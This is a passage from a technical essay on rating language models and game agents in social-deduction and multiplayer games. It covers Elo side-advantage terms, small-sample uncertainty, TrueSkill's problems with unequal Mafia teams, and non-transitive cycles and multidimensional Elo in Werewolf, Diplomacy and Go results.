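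Even under the balanced rules, the village has an advantage of about 47 points, and only 41 points separate first place from fourth. An agent that always played for the village could therefore gain several places without playing any better. Game Arena avoids this mainly by assigning seats at random over a very large number of games. A tournament with a few dozen games can't rely on random assignment, so it should either have every agent play each side equally often or include the extra term.

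The comparison between 176 and 151 has limits. The 151 points describe what happens when two players face each other among a random mix of teammates. A village made up of the best model would probably beat two Werewolves played by the worst model more than 70% of the time, because the differences in skill would add up. The advantage may also depend on who is playing, but a single term *h* makes it the same for every agent.

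### What ten matches can establish

Foaster, a French start-up, ran a much smaller Werewolf tournament. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, each game had two Werewolves and four villagers, including a Seer and a Witch, and began with the election of a mayor. One model played both Werewolves and another played the whole village, so each game was a match between two models and didn't need to be split into pairwise results.

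Seven models played in the first round, and each pair played ten games. The Decoder reported ten games per role, which would give each model 120 games, but the published total of 60 per model matches ten per pair. Each model received one Elo rating as a Werewolf and one as a villager, and its overall rating was the average of the two. GPT-5 ranked first with an overall rating of 1,492, based on 1,508 as a Werewolf and 1,476 as a villager.

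Ten matches provide very little evidence about the relative skill of two closely matched models. If two models are exactly equal, about a third of their ten-match series will end 7–3 or more lopsided. Seven models make 21 pairings, so we would expect about seven such results even if all the models were equally skilled. A 7–3 result is consistent with the winner being anywhere from about 70 Elo points weaker to about 365 points stronger. A 10–0 result is much stronger evidence, but the true gap could still be as small as about 150 points.

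The table below shows roughly how many games two agents must play before the 95% margin of error is no larger than the gap between them.

| True gap in Elo points | Stronger agent's win rate | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 185 |
| 100 | 64% | 45 |
| 200 | 76% | 10 |

A ten-game series between two models is just about enough to detect a gap of 200 Elo points, though it would still miss the gap about half the time. There is even less evidence about performance in each role. If the models swapped sides halfway, each pairing had only five games with a given model as the Werewolves.

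The tournament as a whole supports stronger conclusions than any one pairing, because each model played 60 matches. GPT-5 won 58 of them (96.7%). The 95% range for its true win rate against this field is about 89% to 99%, so it was almost certainly the best of the seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 38 wins and Gemini 2.5 Flash third with 31. Chance could easily produce a difference of seven wins, so the order of those two is unsettled.

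The size of GPT-5's lead is also less certain than its precise rating suggests, because a single game can greatly change the rating of an agent that wins almost every time. A batch fit to 58 wins and 2 losses would put GPT-5 about 585 points above its average opponent. One more loss in those 60 games would reduce the lead to about 510 points, and one fewer would increase it to about 710. Near an even record, one extra win in 60 games moves the estimate by only about 12 points.

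Rating each role separately removes the need to estimate *h*, because each rating absorbs it. But this also makes it risky to compare a model's two ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,360 as a villager and 1,163 as a Werewolf, which may mean it detects lies better than it tells them, or that villagers have an easier job under these rules. It is safer to compare its villager rating with other models' villager ratings.

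Clocktower Radio, a leaderboard for another social-deduction game with a good and an evil team, reports a margin of error with each rating. Two models play mirrored games, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the results into ratings. Kimi K2.6 led with 1,747 ± 105 after 34 matches, and GPT-5.2 was fourth with 1,698 ± 61 after 82. Kimi K2.6's rating is much less certain, and the 49-point gap could easily be due to chance. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of games, so GPT-5.2 would need around 760 matches to bring its margin down to ± 20.

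### The Diplodocus tournament

An Elo formula can also rate all the players in a game at once, without splitting the game into pairs. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues used such a formula to rate their no-press Diplomacy agents, which they tested in 200 seven-player games with 62 human players.

Each game had one agent and six humans. Everyone was anonymous, and the humans knew that one player was a program but not which one. Four agents played 50 games each. Two were versions of Diplodocus, which had learned by playing against itself while staying close to human habits. The other two were BRBot, which had trained against an imitation of human players, and DORA, which had learned entirely from self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues paid the humans by the hour so that nobody would earn more by colluding.

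The ranking covers the 43 participants who had played at least five games. The top six by Elo are below, with one standard error after each average.

| Player | Games | Average score | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 181 |
| Human | 13 | 25% ± 6% | 162 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 152 |
| Human | 7 | 22% ± 9% | 138 |
| Human | 57 | 22% ± 3% | 136 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 119 |

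The average scores would put Diplodocus-Low second, but by Elo it came third, behind a human. BRBot likewise fell behind two humans with lower averages. The reason is that the Elo formula adjusts for the starting country and the strength of the opposition:

expected share of player *i* = 10^((rating of *i* + advantage of *i*'s country) ÷ 400) ÷ (the sum of the same quantity for all seven players)

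Bakhtin and colleagues estimated the seven country terms together with the ratings. France had the largest advantage, at +59 points, followed by Turkey at +27 and Germany at +18. Russia (−16), Italy (−21), Austria (−24) and England (−43) were below average. If all seven players were equally skilled, the formula would give France an expected 19.7% of the points and England 10.9%, rather than a seventh each.

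For example, suppose two players both average 20% against opponents rated zero, but one always plays France and the other always plays England. The France player gets a rating of about 3, because 20% is barely above the average score for France. The England player gets about 123, because 20% is nearly double the average score for England.

The second-placed human must have played harder countries, faced stronger opponents, or both. With only 13 games, that player could not have played each of the seven countries equally often. The higher rating can't come from the prior, which pulls ratings towards zero, most strongly for players with few games.

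Neither order is well established, because the gap between Diplodocus-Low and the human was one percentage point by average score and ten points by Elo, far smaller than the standard errors. Bakhtin and colleagues say the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even clearly better than BRBot. Three expert players who reviewed anonymised games all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, but two preferred Low, while the third preferred High and called Low "very weak."

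The minimum number of games required also affects who ranks first. Two humans had higher average scores than every agent, one with 35% over two games and the other with 29% in a single game, but the cut-off excludes them. A prior is less arbitrary because it keeps such players in the table but holds their ratings close to zero until they have played more. Bakhtin and colleagues used a weak prior, with a standard deviation of about 350 Elo points. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

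The seven-player formula improves on splitting games into pairs because it enters each game into the fit once, as one set of shares, and takes account of the size of each player's share. But it still assumes that the ratio between two players' expected shares stays the same whoever else is playing. If France is expected to score twice as much as Germany, that must hold whether Italy plays cautiously or attacks France at the first opportunity. This seems unlikely in Diplomacy, where so much of the game consists of getting a third player to help.

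## TrueSkill ratings for teams

Live arenas often mix two-player, six-player and team games, and new agents have played far fewer games than those that joined months ago. Several arenas therefore use TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft built to match players on its Xbox Live gaming service.

TextArena, an open collection of text games in which language models and people play each other online, uses TrueSkill to rate players. In *TextArena*, Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose it because it can rate teams as well as individuals, handles matches of any size, allows for uncertainty about newcomers, and reached a reliable estimate sooner than Elo in their experiments. The *MINDGAMES* competition, which ran on TextArena, used TrueSkill for much the same reasons.

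### One game, step by step

TrueSkill, introduced by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel (2006) in *TrueSkill*, rates each agent with a bell curve over its possible skill levels. The mean is the best estimate of the agent's skill, and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty in that estimate. Every player starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3, or about 8.33, so nearly all of the starting curve lies between 0 and 50.

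The method also assumes that an agent's performance varies from game to game. Performance in one game follows a second bell curve, centred on the agent's true skill, with a standard deviation (usually written β) of 25/6, or about 4.17. The agent that performs better wins. If two agents' skills differ by 4.17 points, the stronger wins about 76% of the time, so that gap is equivalent to roughly 200 Elo points.

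After a game, Bayes' rule gives new beliefs that take account of the result. These are no longer perfect bell curves, so TrueSkill replaces each with the closest one. For two players and no draws, the calculation starts with the total uncertainty and the winner's expected lead:

*c* = √(2β² + winner's deviation² + loser's deviation²)

*t* = (winner's mean − loser's mean) ÷ *c*

It then needs two correction factors. *v* is the height of the standard bell curve at *t*, divided by the area under the curve to the left of *t*, and *w* = *v* × (*v* + *t*). Both are large when the result is a surprise and close to zero when it isn't. The update is:

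winner's new mean = old mean + (winner's deviation² ÷ *c*) × *v*

loser's new mean = old mean − (loser's deviation² ÷ *c*) × *v*

each player's new deviation² = old deviation² × (1 − (old deviation² ÷ *c*²) × *w*)

For two newcomers, *c* is 13.18, *t* is 0, *v* is 0.798 and *w* is 0.637. Each mean moves by 69.4 ÷ 13.18 × 0.798 = 4.2 points, so the winner's rises to 29.2 and the loser's falls to 20.8. Both standard deviations fall to 7.2.

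After that one game, TrueSkill would give the winner a 76% chance in a rematch, whereas Elo with equal starting ratings and a K of 20 would give 53%. The difference comes from TrueSkill's starting deviation, which is equivalent to about 400 Elo points. Assuming that skills vary so widely may suit strangers on Xbox better than a dozen language models of similar strength. Herbrich and colleagues found that skills are much closer together in games with a lot of luck.

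The size of the change also depends on how much each agent has played. If a newcomer beats an established agent with a mean of 25 and a deviation of 2, the newcomer gains 5.3 points and the established agent loses 0.3. Elo with a single K would move both by the same amount.

Xbox Live displayed each player's mean skill estimate minus three standard deviations, to stop newcomers from topping the leaderboard after a lucky start. Everyone starts at 0 on this scale, and the winner of the first game rises to 7.6.

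### Two against four

Herbrich and colleagues define a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances. Adding 10 points to every agent's rating therefore changes no prediction when the teams are equal in size, but it raises a larger team's total by more than a smaller team's.

In a six-player game of Mafia (also called Werewolf) with two mafia and four townspeople, all newcomers, the town's total rating is 100 and the mafia's is 50. The standard deviation of the difference is √(6 × 17.4 + 6 × 69.4) = 22.8, so the town's 50-point lead is 2.19 standard deviations and its predicted chance of winning is 98.6%.

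This prediction is false for Mafia, because its rules compensate the smaller side for having fewer players. One team in the *MINDGAMES* competition reported that its agent won 88% to 96% of its games as mafia.

The error also affects the ratings. TrueSkill treats a town win as almost certain, so it moves each player's rating by only 0.1 points. When the mafia win, each of them gains 7.7 points and each townsperson loses 7.7. An agent's early rating would therefore depend heavily on how often it had been mafia.

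Each mafia win raises two agents' ratings and lowers four by the same amount, so the pool's average rating falls. Suppose all the agents are equally skilled, they rotate through the roles, and each side wins half the time. The formula can predict even odds only if four times the average rating equals twice the average rating, which is true only at 0, so the average drifts from 25 towards 0 over time.

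An organiser can fix this by averaging the members' performances instead of adding them, or by giving each townsperson half the weight of a mafia member, which has the same effect. Lee's Python package *TrueSkill* (2018) accepts such weights, although they are meant for players who miss part of a game. The organiser can also add a term for the side, like the *h* in the Elo formula. The table shows how far each player's mean would move after the first game.

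| Version | Town's predicted chance | If the mafia win | If the town wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 98.6% | Mafia +7.7, town −7.7 | Mafia −0.1, town +0.1 |
| Average, or half weight for townspeople | 50% | Mafia +3.4, town −1.7 | Mafia −3.4, town +1.7 |
| Sum, with 50 extra points for the mafia side | 50% | Mafia +2.4, town −2.4 | Mafia −2.4, town +2.4 |

Averaging players' ratings isn't enough, because it predicts even odds whenever all players are equally rated, even though one side may have an advantage. It also predicts that adding a fifth townsperson of average skill would make no difference. It is probably safest to average the ratings and also estimate the side's advantage from the results. One way is to add the same imaginary teammate to every mafia team, so that this teammate's rating accounts for the advantage.

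There is little direct evidence on how much such repairs improve predictions. Nikolenko and Sirotkin, in *Extensions of the TrueSkill Rating System*, studied a Russian quiz game in which teams of six often play one or two players short. A missing player weakens such a team very little, but summing the players' skills predicts a large drop in performance. They replaced the sum with a discounted average in a version of TrueSkill that they had already changed in another way. The new version predicted 75 tournaments better and 70 worse, which is almost no difference. Giving the team's best players extra weight improved predictions in one version and worsened them in another. But five against six is a much milder mismatch than two against four, so the repair should matter more in Mafia.

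It isn't clear whether TextArena makes any such repair. Neither the main text of Guertler and colleagues' paper nor TextArena's *How We Calculate TrueSkill* explains how hidden-role teams enter the calculation. The latter describes only a modified version of TrueSkill with a separate rating for each game. TextArena might treat two mafia as one team and four townspeople as the other, which would cause the problem above unless it corrects for team size. Or it might rank all six players individually, with the winners tied for first. That would avoid the size problem, but it would treat every result as evidence that teammates had played equally well.

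In *MINDGAMES*, five of the six entries that finished in the top three of their Mafia divisions ended with scores below the starting mean of 25, which is strange for the best agents in a pool. This is weak evidence of the downward drift, because a leaderboard that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean would also produce such scores.

### Who earned the win

TrueSkill's only inputs from a game are who was on each team and which team won. If two teammates have the same deviation, their means move by the same amount, even if one played much better than the other.

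Microsoft Research compares rating individuals from team results to weighing four objects on a balance that must hold two on each side. If the same two objects always go together, the balance can show which pair is heavier but not which object in a pair is heavier. Regrouping the objects makes it possible to compare them individually. Similarly, two agents with equal ratings will stay equal, however many games they play together, until they play with other teammates.

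Even with reshuffled teams, this takes many games. Microsoft Research estimates the minimum as follows:

games per agent = players per game × log₂(number of agents) ÷ log₂(number of possible finishing orders)

Sorting 50 agents takes roughly 50 × log₂(50) = 282 yes-or-no answers. A game between two teams supplies only one, however many players take part. A free-for-all among eight players supplies about 15, because it has 40,320 possible finishing orders.

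| Game | Minimum games per player, for 50 players |
|---|---|
| Eight players, each for themselves | 3 |
| Two players | 12 |
| Two teams of four | 46 |
| Two teams of eight | 91 |

The formula assumes that the better side always wins and that each match is evenly balanced beforehand. Microsoft Research says the number of games actually needed can be up to three times higher. The final stage of *MINDGAMES* had 55 agents playing Mafia, so the formula gives a minimum of 35 games each, or perhaps 105 in practice. The organisers required 50, which may be enough for a rough ranking, but separating agents of similar strength takes far more games, for the same reasons as under Elo.

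Reshuffling teams also can't help if a team's skill isn't the sum of its members' skills. A sum implies that a strong partner fully makes up for a weak one, but in Werewolf a clumsy liar can expose a partner who has played perfectly. Herbrich and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem in the video game *Halo 2*, where they compared TrueSkill with a form of Elo that splits each game into pairs and averages the rating changes. TrueSkill made fewer wrong predictions in three of the four types of game. In the fourth, with teams of four, it was wrong 35.2% of the time and Elo 34.9%. TrueSkill was also worse at identifying likely draws there. Herbrich and colleagues suspect this was because most of the games were capture-the-flag, where adding up individual skills may not work.

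Another approach is to credit individual play. De Bois, Parmentier and colleagues (2025) did this for the team video game *League of Legends* in *PandaSkill*. For each role, they trained a model to predict from a player's statistics whether that player had won. They turned the predictions into scores, ranked all ten players by score, and updated the ratings as if the game had been a free-for-all. In one match, this raised the ratings of some players on each team and lowered those of others.

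Microsoft Research long resisted using individual statistics because it thought players would chase them at their team's expense, although its later system, TrueSkill 2, does use individual scores. The problem in Werewolf is more basic, because the proxy measures tested in Game Arena barely separated the models. Without a statistic that reflects good play, reshuffling teams is the better option.

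### Placings and OpenSkill

TrueSkill treats a free-for-all as a match between teams of one. It assumes that each player outperformed the one who finished next, and then adjusts all the ratings together. In Microsoft Research's example with eight newcomers, the winner's rating rises to 36.8 and the last-placed player's falls to 13.2. The deviations for these two players fall to 5.7, but those for the players in fourth and fifth fall further, to 4.9, because the middle players have opponents both above and below them.

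TrueSkill can handle ties among several teams badly, which matters in Diplomacy because a solo win leaves six players tied for second. It counts two performances as a draw if they differ by less than a set margin, but it compares only neighbours in the finishing order. Nikolenko and Sirotkin point out that the last of several tied teams can therefore have a performance far from that of the first, and even above the winner's. They changed the system to require the performances of all tied teams to be close to one shared level. With that change, it predicted 110 tournaments better than standard TrueSkill and 40 worse.

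OpenSkill is a free alternative to TrueSkill, which Microsoft restricts to Xbox Live games and non-commercial projects. It uses simpler update rules that Ruby Weng and Chih-Jen Lin published in 2011. Agents still have a mean and a deviation, but the mean moves much as it does in Elo:

change in mean = (deviation² ÷ *c*) × (actual score − expected score)

With the same starting values, the winner's rating after a first game rises to 27.6 instead of 29.2, and its deviation falls only to 8.1. In a free-for-all, one version of the rules adds up these changes over all of an agent's opponents.

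Another version uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole finishing orders. Each agent's chance of finishing first is proportional to its strength, and the same rule then applies to second place among the remaining agents. If A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the chance that they finish in that order is 3/6 × 2/3, or one third.

OpenSkill also adds up the skills of teammates, so it has the same problem with unequal teams. In a Mafia game among six newcomers, the Weng–Lin formula would give the town about a 91% chance of winning.

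In *A Quick Rating System Comparison*, Haskin tested these methods on 95,562 games from the finals of Halite, a programming contest in which two to six bots play a free-for-all. He fitted the ratings to 90% of the games, then counted how often they ranked two players in the wrong order in the other 10%.

| Method | Errors, games in original order | Errors, games shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce, fitted to all games at once | 43.9% | 43.9% |
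| TrueSkill, no drift | 44.2% | 47.4% |
| Weng–Lin, pairs | 44.6% | 46.8% |
| TrueSkill, default settings | 44.7% | 47.7% |
| Weng–Lin, Plackett–Luce | 45.8% | 47.1% |

All the error rates are high because most of the bots were close in skill. "Drift" is a small amount of uncertainty that TrueSkill adds before every game in case a player has changed. The bots in the finals couldn't change, so Haskin got better predictions by switching drift off. Switching it off should also improve predictions for a language model with a fixed version and prompt.

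In Haskin's test on Halite, the order of the games mattered more than the choice between TrueSkill and the Weng–Lin rules. In the original order, lopsided early games roughly sorted the bots, and closer games later refined their ratings. Shuffling the games made every method that updates after each game less accurate, but didn't affect the batch fit. A finished tournament can use the batch fit, though a live arena may need instant updates. The test doesn't show how any of these methods handle teams, because Halite has none.

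### What the deviation leaves out

If TrueSkill's assumptions are correct, there is about a 95% chance that an agent's skill lies within two standard deviations of its mean. The standard deviation accounts for luck in individual games and the limited number of games played, but not for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

In the Mafia example, the first mafia win moves every rating by 7.7 points, largely because of a mistaken prediction, yet every deviation falls from 8.3 to 7.8. Every decisive game reduces the deviation, though drift adds a small amount back. After hundreds of games, an agent's rating can therefore look precise even if the formula behind it predicts badly.

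The deviation can be too small even when skills do add up. Suppose two newcomers always play on the same team. We can estimate their combined skill from the results, but not how it is split between them, so neither agent's deviation should fall below about 5.9. TrueSkill stores a separate curve for each agent and doesn't track the correlation between their skills, so both deviations keep falling well past that point.

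Drift has the opposite effect. With the default settings, an agent's deviation never falls much below 0.8 in evenly matched two-player games, however many it plays. The resulting 95% range is about 75 Elo points either way, far too wide to separate agents of similar strength.

The deviation also doesn't show how an agent would do in a different pool. TextArena's human entry has a similar problem, because Guertler and colleagues combine all the human players into one competitor called "Humanity." More games reduce the deviation of its rating as if one person had played them all, even though the next human player could be a beginner.

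## When agents beat each other in a circle

Elo and TrueSkill rate every agent on a single scale from weak to strong, so neither can represent a circle. For example, in a made-up two-player game with four agents, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and all three beat D 60% of the time. Similar circles occur in poker, where a bluffer beats a player who folds too easily, the player who folds too easily beats one who calls every bet, and the player who calls every bet beats the bluffer.

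| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Average | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 30% | 60% | 53.3% | 70 |
| B | 30% | – | 70% | 60% | 53.3% | 70 |
| C | 70% | 30% | – | 60% | 53.3% | 70 |
| D | 40% | 40% | 40% | – | 40% | 0 |

The Elo column comes from a Bradley–Terry fit that fixes D's rating at zero and assumes every pair plays equally often. The fit predicts D's win rates exactly, but it gives A, B and C equal ratings and so predicts 50% for matchups among them that actually split 70–30.

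The fit matches only total scores, so A, B and C would get the same ratings whether they were evenly matched or each beat the next 99% of the time. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about rock-paper-scissors, where Elo rates all three moves equal and can't predict which of two different moves will win.

A three-way tie is easily broken, even though it might seem a fair ranking because none of the three agents is better overall. Suppose someone enters a second copy of C under another name. The two copies split their games with each other, and each plays everyone else exactly as C did.

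| | Average before | Average after | Elo before | Elo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53.3% | 47.5% | 70 | 43 |
| B | 53.3% | 57.5% | 70 | 99 |
| C (each copy) | 53.3% | 52.5% | 70 | 71 |
| D | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 |

B now leads because it beats C and the pool has more copies of C. A drops because it loses to C. No agent's play has changed. Elo predicts that B will win 58% of its games against A, but B actually wins 30%. With six copies of C in the pool, A's average win rate would fall to 38.8%, below D's 40%, though A would still beat D 60% of the time.

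Copies can change the Elo ratings without any cheating, because companies often enter several versions of the same model. Adding a copy changes the ratings only because the results don't fit the Elo model perfectly. Balduzzi and colleagues also worry about training methods that use Elo to decide which agents to keep, since an agent could survive just because the pool is full of opponents it beats.

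### Splitting the table in two

Balduzzi and colleagues split a table of win rates into a part that ratings can explain and a remainder. They first convert each win rate into the rating gap that would produce it, so 70% becomes 147 Elo points and 60% becomes 70. Each agent's rating is its average lead over the whole pool, including a lead of zero over itself. A leads B by 147, trails C by 147 and leads D by 70, so its average over four agents is 17.6. B and C also get 17.6, and D gets −52.8.

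The differences between these ratings are the transitive part of the table, and whatever remains is the cyclic part.

| Pairing | Lead in Elo points | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 147 | 0 | 147 |
| B over C | 147 | 0 | 147 |
| C over A | 147 | 0 | 147 |
| A, B or C over D | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Elo can reproduce a table exactly only if, for every three agents, the rating leads of the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first add up to zero. For A, B and C they add up to 442, so Elo cannot reproduce their results exactly.

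The split doesn't reliably separate skill from style, because it depends on which agents are in the pool. After the second copy of C joins, the same calculation gives A −15, B 44, C 14 and D −56, so part of the circle now appears as a difference in skill.

### Multidimensional Elo

Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues propose, keeps the ordinary rating and adds terms for the cyclic part. The simplest version gives each agent two more numbers, *x* and *y*:

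lead of A over B = A's rating − B's rating + (*x* of A × *y* of B) − (*y* of A × *x* of B)

The usual Elo curve then turns the lead into an expected score. These values reproduce every result in the four-agent table:

| | Rating | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 13.0 | 0 |
| B | 70 | −6.5 | 11.3 |
| C | 70 | −6.5 | −11.3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B have equal ratings, so only the extra terms matter. They give A an advantage of 13.0 × 11.3 = 147 points, or a 70% chance of beating B. On a plot of *x* against *y*, A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle, and each beats the next one anticlockwise. D is at the centre, where the extra terms are always zero.

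Balduzzi and colleagues tried this version on seven variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. Zen and two of the AlphaGo variants had beaten each other in a circle. One of those variants had a value network, which evaluates positions, and the other had a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Pairing | Actual result | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value variant beats policy variant | 70% | 41% | 72% |
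| Policy variant beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value variant | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The new method's better fit is not very surprising, though, because it has 24 parameters to fit the 28 pairings among eight programs, while Elo has eight.

Predicting unseen results is a harder test. In *On the Limitations of Elo*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) hid a fifth of the pairings in payoff tables from many games and had several methods predict them. Their method, which is related to multidimensional Elo, did better on average than the original with fewer numbers per agent, and gained most in strongly cyclic games. On tables of random results, using more numbers per agent made the predictions worse because the methods were fitting noise. They may also fit noise in a small tournament between language models.

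Marris and colleagues point out that multidimensional Elo describes each agent with several numbers, so it gives no ranking by itself. Sorting by the rating alone leaves A, B and C tied, and that rating still changes when a copy of C is added. The extra terms describe only how one agent does against another, so they can't represent how a teammate or a third player affects the result.

### No circle, but still no fit

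Even without circles, Elo is correct only if rating gaps also add up. Bertrand and colleagues show that when they don't, Elo can rank agents in the wrong order.

Suppose P beats both Q and R 55% of the time, and Q beats R 95% of the time. There is no circle, and the natural order is P, Q, R. But P's average win rate is 55% and Q's is 70%, so Elo rates Q at 231, P at 155 and R at 0. It predicts that Q will beat P 61% of the time, but P wins 55% of their games.

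More generally, suppose the best agent beats each of the other two with probability *g*, and the second beats the third with probability *d*. The second agent's total score is then 1 − *g* + *d* and the best agent's is 2*g*, so Elo ranks the second agent above the best whenever *d* is greater than 3*g* − 1. If *g* is 60%, this happens when *d* is above 80%. It can't happen if *g* is two thirds or more.

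Whether Q's higher rating is a mistake depends on what the rating is for. Q is the better choice against an opponent drawn at random from this pool, because it wins more often overall. Bertrand and colleagues call the rating a failure because Elo is supposed to predict who wins a given match, and here it predicts the wrong winner.

Rating gaps also failed to add up in the poker results from Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues. GPT-5.2 beat every opponent, with win rates from 57% to 76%, and Grok 4 beat GPT-5 mini in 90% of their matches. If the gaps added up, GPT-5.2 would have beaten GPT-5 mini at least 92% of the time. The three models do not form a circle. Grok 4 seems to have been unusually good at exploiting a weak opponent.

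Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each agent two numbers, a strength and a consistency:

lead of P over Q = P's consistency × Q's consistency × (P's strength − Q's strength)

A consistent agent reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. In the example, P could have a strength of 2 and a consistency of 1.1, Q could have 1 and 32, and R could have 0 and 16. P's lead over Q is then 1.1 × 32 × 1 = 35 points, or a 55% win rate. P's lead over R is also 35 points, and Q's lead over R is 512 points, or a 95% win rate. Sorting by strength gives the right order. Other values would fit equally well, because three results can't determine six numbers.

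This formula covers tables without circles. The more general version drops the separate rating and gives each agent a pair of numbers like the *x* and *y* above. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, borderline cases aside, one pair per agent produces either a table with no circles or one in which a single circle runs through every agent. The A, B, C, D table mixes the two, so it needs two pairs per agent.

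### Where circles are most common

If circles are common only among weak or middling agents, they matter less for a leaderboard of the best models. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) claim that many games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top when their strategies are stacked by skill and the width at each level shows how much those strategies beat each other in circles. The stack is widest around the middle and narrow at both ends. Middling players have many different styles, each with its own weaknesses, while results among the best players depend more on skill and less on style.

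To measure the width, Czarnecki and colleagues looked for a mix of agents that no agent in the pool could beat on average (a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table). They removed those agents as one layer and repeated the process on the rest. In the four-agent example, A, B and C form the top layer and D forms the next. Large layers are a sign that agents beat each other in a circle.

They tested the claim on nine two-player zero-sum games:

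- Hex on a 3×3 board
- Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards
- Quoridor, a game of racing and building walls, on 3×3 and 4×4 boards
- tic-tac-toe, and a reversed version in which making a line loses
- Connect Four
- the video game StarCraft II

Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 search programs for each board game, including some that played to lose. For StarCraft II, they used 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar. All nine games showed the expected shape, but the researchers caution that the StarCraft II result partly reflects how AlphaStar was trained. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counts three-way circles and reports the same shape in real-world chess.

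Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that very long circles are possible in games with many moves. Two Go programs could use their early moves to signal who they are, and then one could lose on purpose according to a list agreed in advance. Enough such programs could form a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies, but people and ordinary programs have no reason to play this way.

Some games did not fit this pattern. In Blotto, where two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, the layers kept growing with skill. Kuhn poker, a tiny game with three cards, looked similar. Both depend on hidden or simultaneous choices, as Diplomacy and Werewolf do, so circles may not disappear among strong agents in Diplomacy and Werewolf. But StarCraft II also hides information, and it did fit the pattern. None of the nine games has more than two players or any conversation, so they provide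 limited evidence either way about games that do.

### Game Arena's Werewolf tournament

Game Arena's Werewolf tournament provides a direct count of cases where language models beat each other in a circle in a game with many players. Eight models, two each from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, played 31,472 games.

Each game used the balanced rules, with roles assigned at random, and one model could occupy several of the eight seats. The Werewolves voted one at a time on a victim, and a moderator revealed the role of anyone who died. During the day, the survivors took turns speaking for at most two rounds, then voted one at a time on whom to exile. Before each decision, a model received a log of everything it was allowed to know and reasoned privately. A model that repeatedly gave unreadable answers lost its turn.

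To look for circles, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted how often each model won a game that another model lost. For each of the 28 pairs of models, they drew an arrow from the model with more such wins to the other. A circle is a loop of arrows, and the full data contained none. In 1,000 random resamples of the same size, the average number of circles was 0.047, so at least 95% of the resamples had none. But when they drew samples of only 1,000 games, the average rose to about 2.

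Most of the circles in the small samples must be noise, since they disappear with more data. The head-to-head results among three agents can fall in eight combinations, two of which are circles, so three equal agents will appear to form a circle a quarter of the time by chance. Eight equal agents form 56 trios and would show about 14 three-way circles, even if each pair played thousands of games. In a tournament the size of Foaster's, with seven models and ten matches per pair, equal models would produce about four such circles.

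Game Arena's small samples had far fewer circles because its models differ in skill, and chance rarely reverses a result between a strong model and a weak one. A reversed result between two neighbours in the ranking only swaps their places, which doesn't create a circle. Circles are most likely to come from a group of closely rated models, such as Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are within 14 Elo points of each other.

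Human games show a similar effect. Bertrand and colleagues fitted their method to 4.7 million online chess games between strong players. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the fit contained no circles. StarCraft II results looked less transitive than chess, even among pairs with more than 200 games. Frequent opponents may not be typical players, but the comparison suggests that circles found from only a few games per pair may not be real.

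Before reporting a circle, an organiser should therefore check that each agent's win rate against the next exceeds 50% by more than the margin of error. A hundred games per pairing would usually be enough for a circle as strong as A, B and C's, but a pairing in which one agent wins 52% of the time would need more than 2,000.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say the Werewolf data is ideal for Elo because it contains no circles. The lack of circles does remove one objection to using Elo, and two voting rules rank the eight models in the same order as Elo does. But as P, Q and R show, Elo's predictions for individual pairings can be wrong even without circles, so they need to be checked separately.

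### What a pooled count can hide

The Werewolf count pools all roles and all combinations of players, so it could hide a circle that depends on either. Suppose that when the village player in a pair is the Seer, X tends to beat Y, Y tends to beat Z and Z tends to beat X, and that the circle reverses when the village player is the Doctor. Both roles come up equally often, so the two circles cancel and all three pairings look even.

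Pooling results across roles can also hide a circle. The Seer is one of six village players, so only a sixth of the comparisons between two models involve it. If X beats Y 60% of the time in those comparisons and 50% in the rest, its pooled win rate is 51.7%, a lead of about 12 Elo points. An ordinary difference in skill could easily mask a lead that small. Other players could have the same effect, for example if X beats Y only when a persuasive model is on X's side.

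When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared pairs of models instead of single models, the clean order disappeared. One pair beat another if both of its members won a game that both members of the other lost. The 28 pairs fell into only six groups, and the top three tied on one measure. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues consider the results too close to interpret and suggest missing data as a possible cause, since 368 of the 756 cells in the table were empty. But 336 of those cells compare pairs that share a model, which their rule excludes. Only 32 of the remaining 420 cells were empty, so close results may be a better explanation than missing data. The analysis doesn't establish or rule out circles that depend on teammates.

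We also can't generalize the Werewolf result to other games. We did not check whether agents form real circles in Diplomacy, bargaining or other hidden-role games.

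## Nash averaging

Adding a copy of C changed the ratings of A and B because a plain average weights every entry in the pool equally. In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which instead calculates each opponent's weight from the results.

### Choosing the weights

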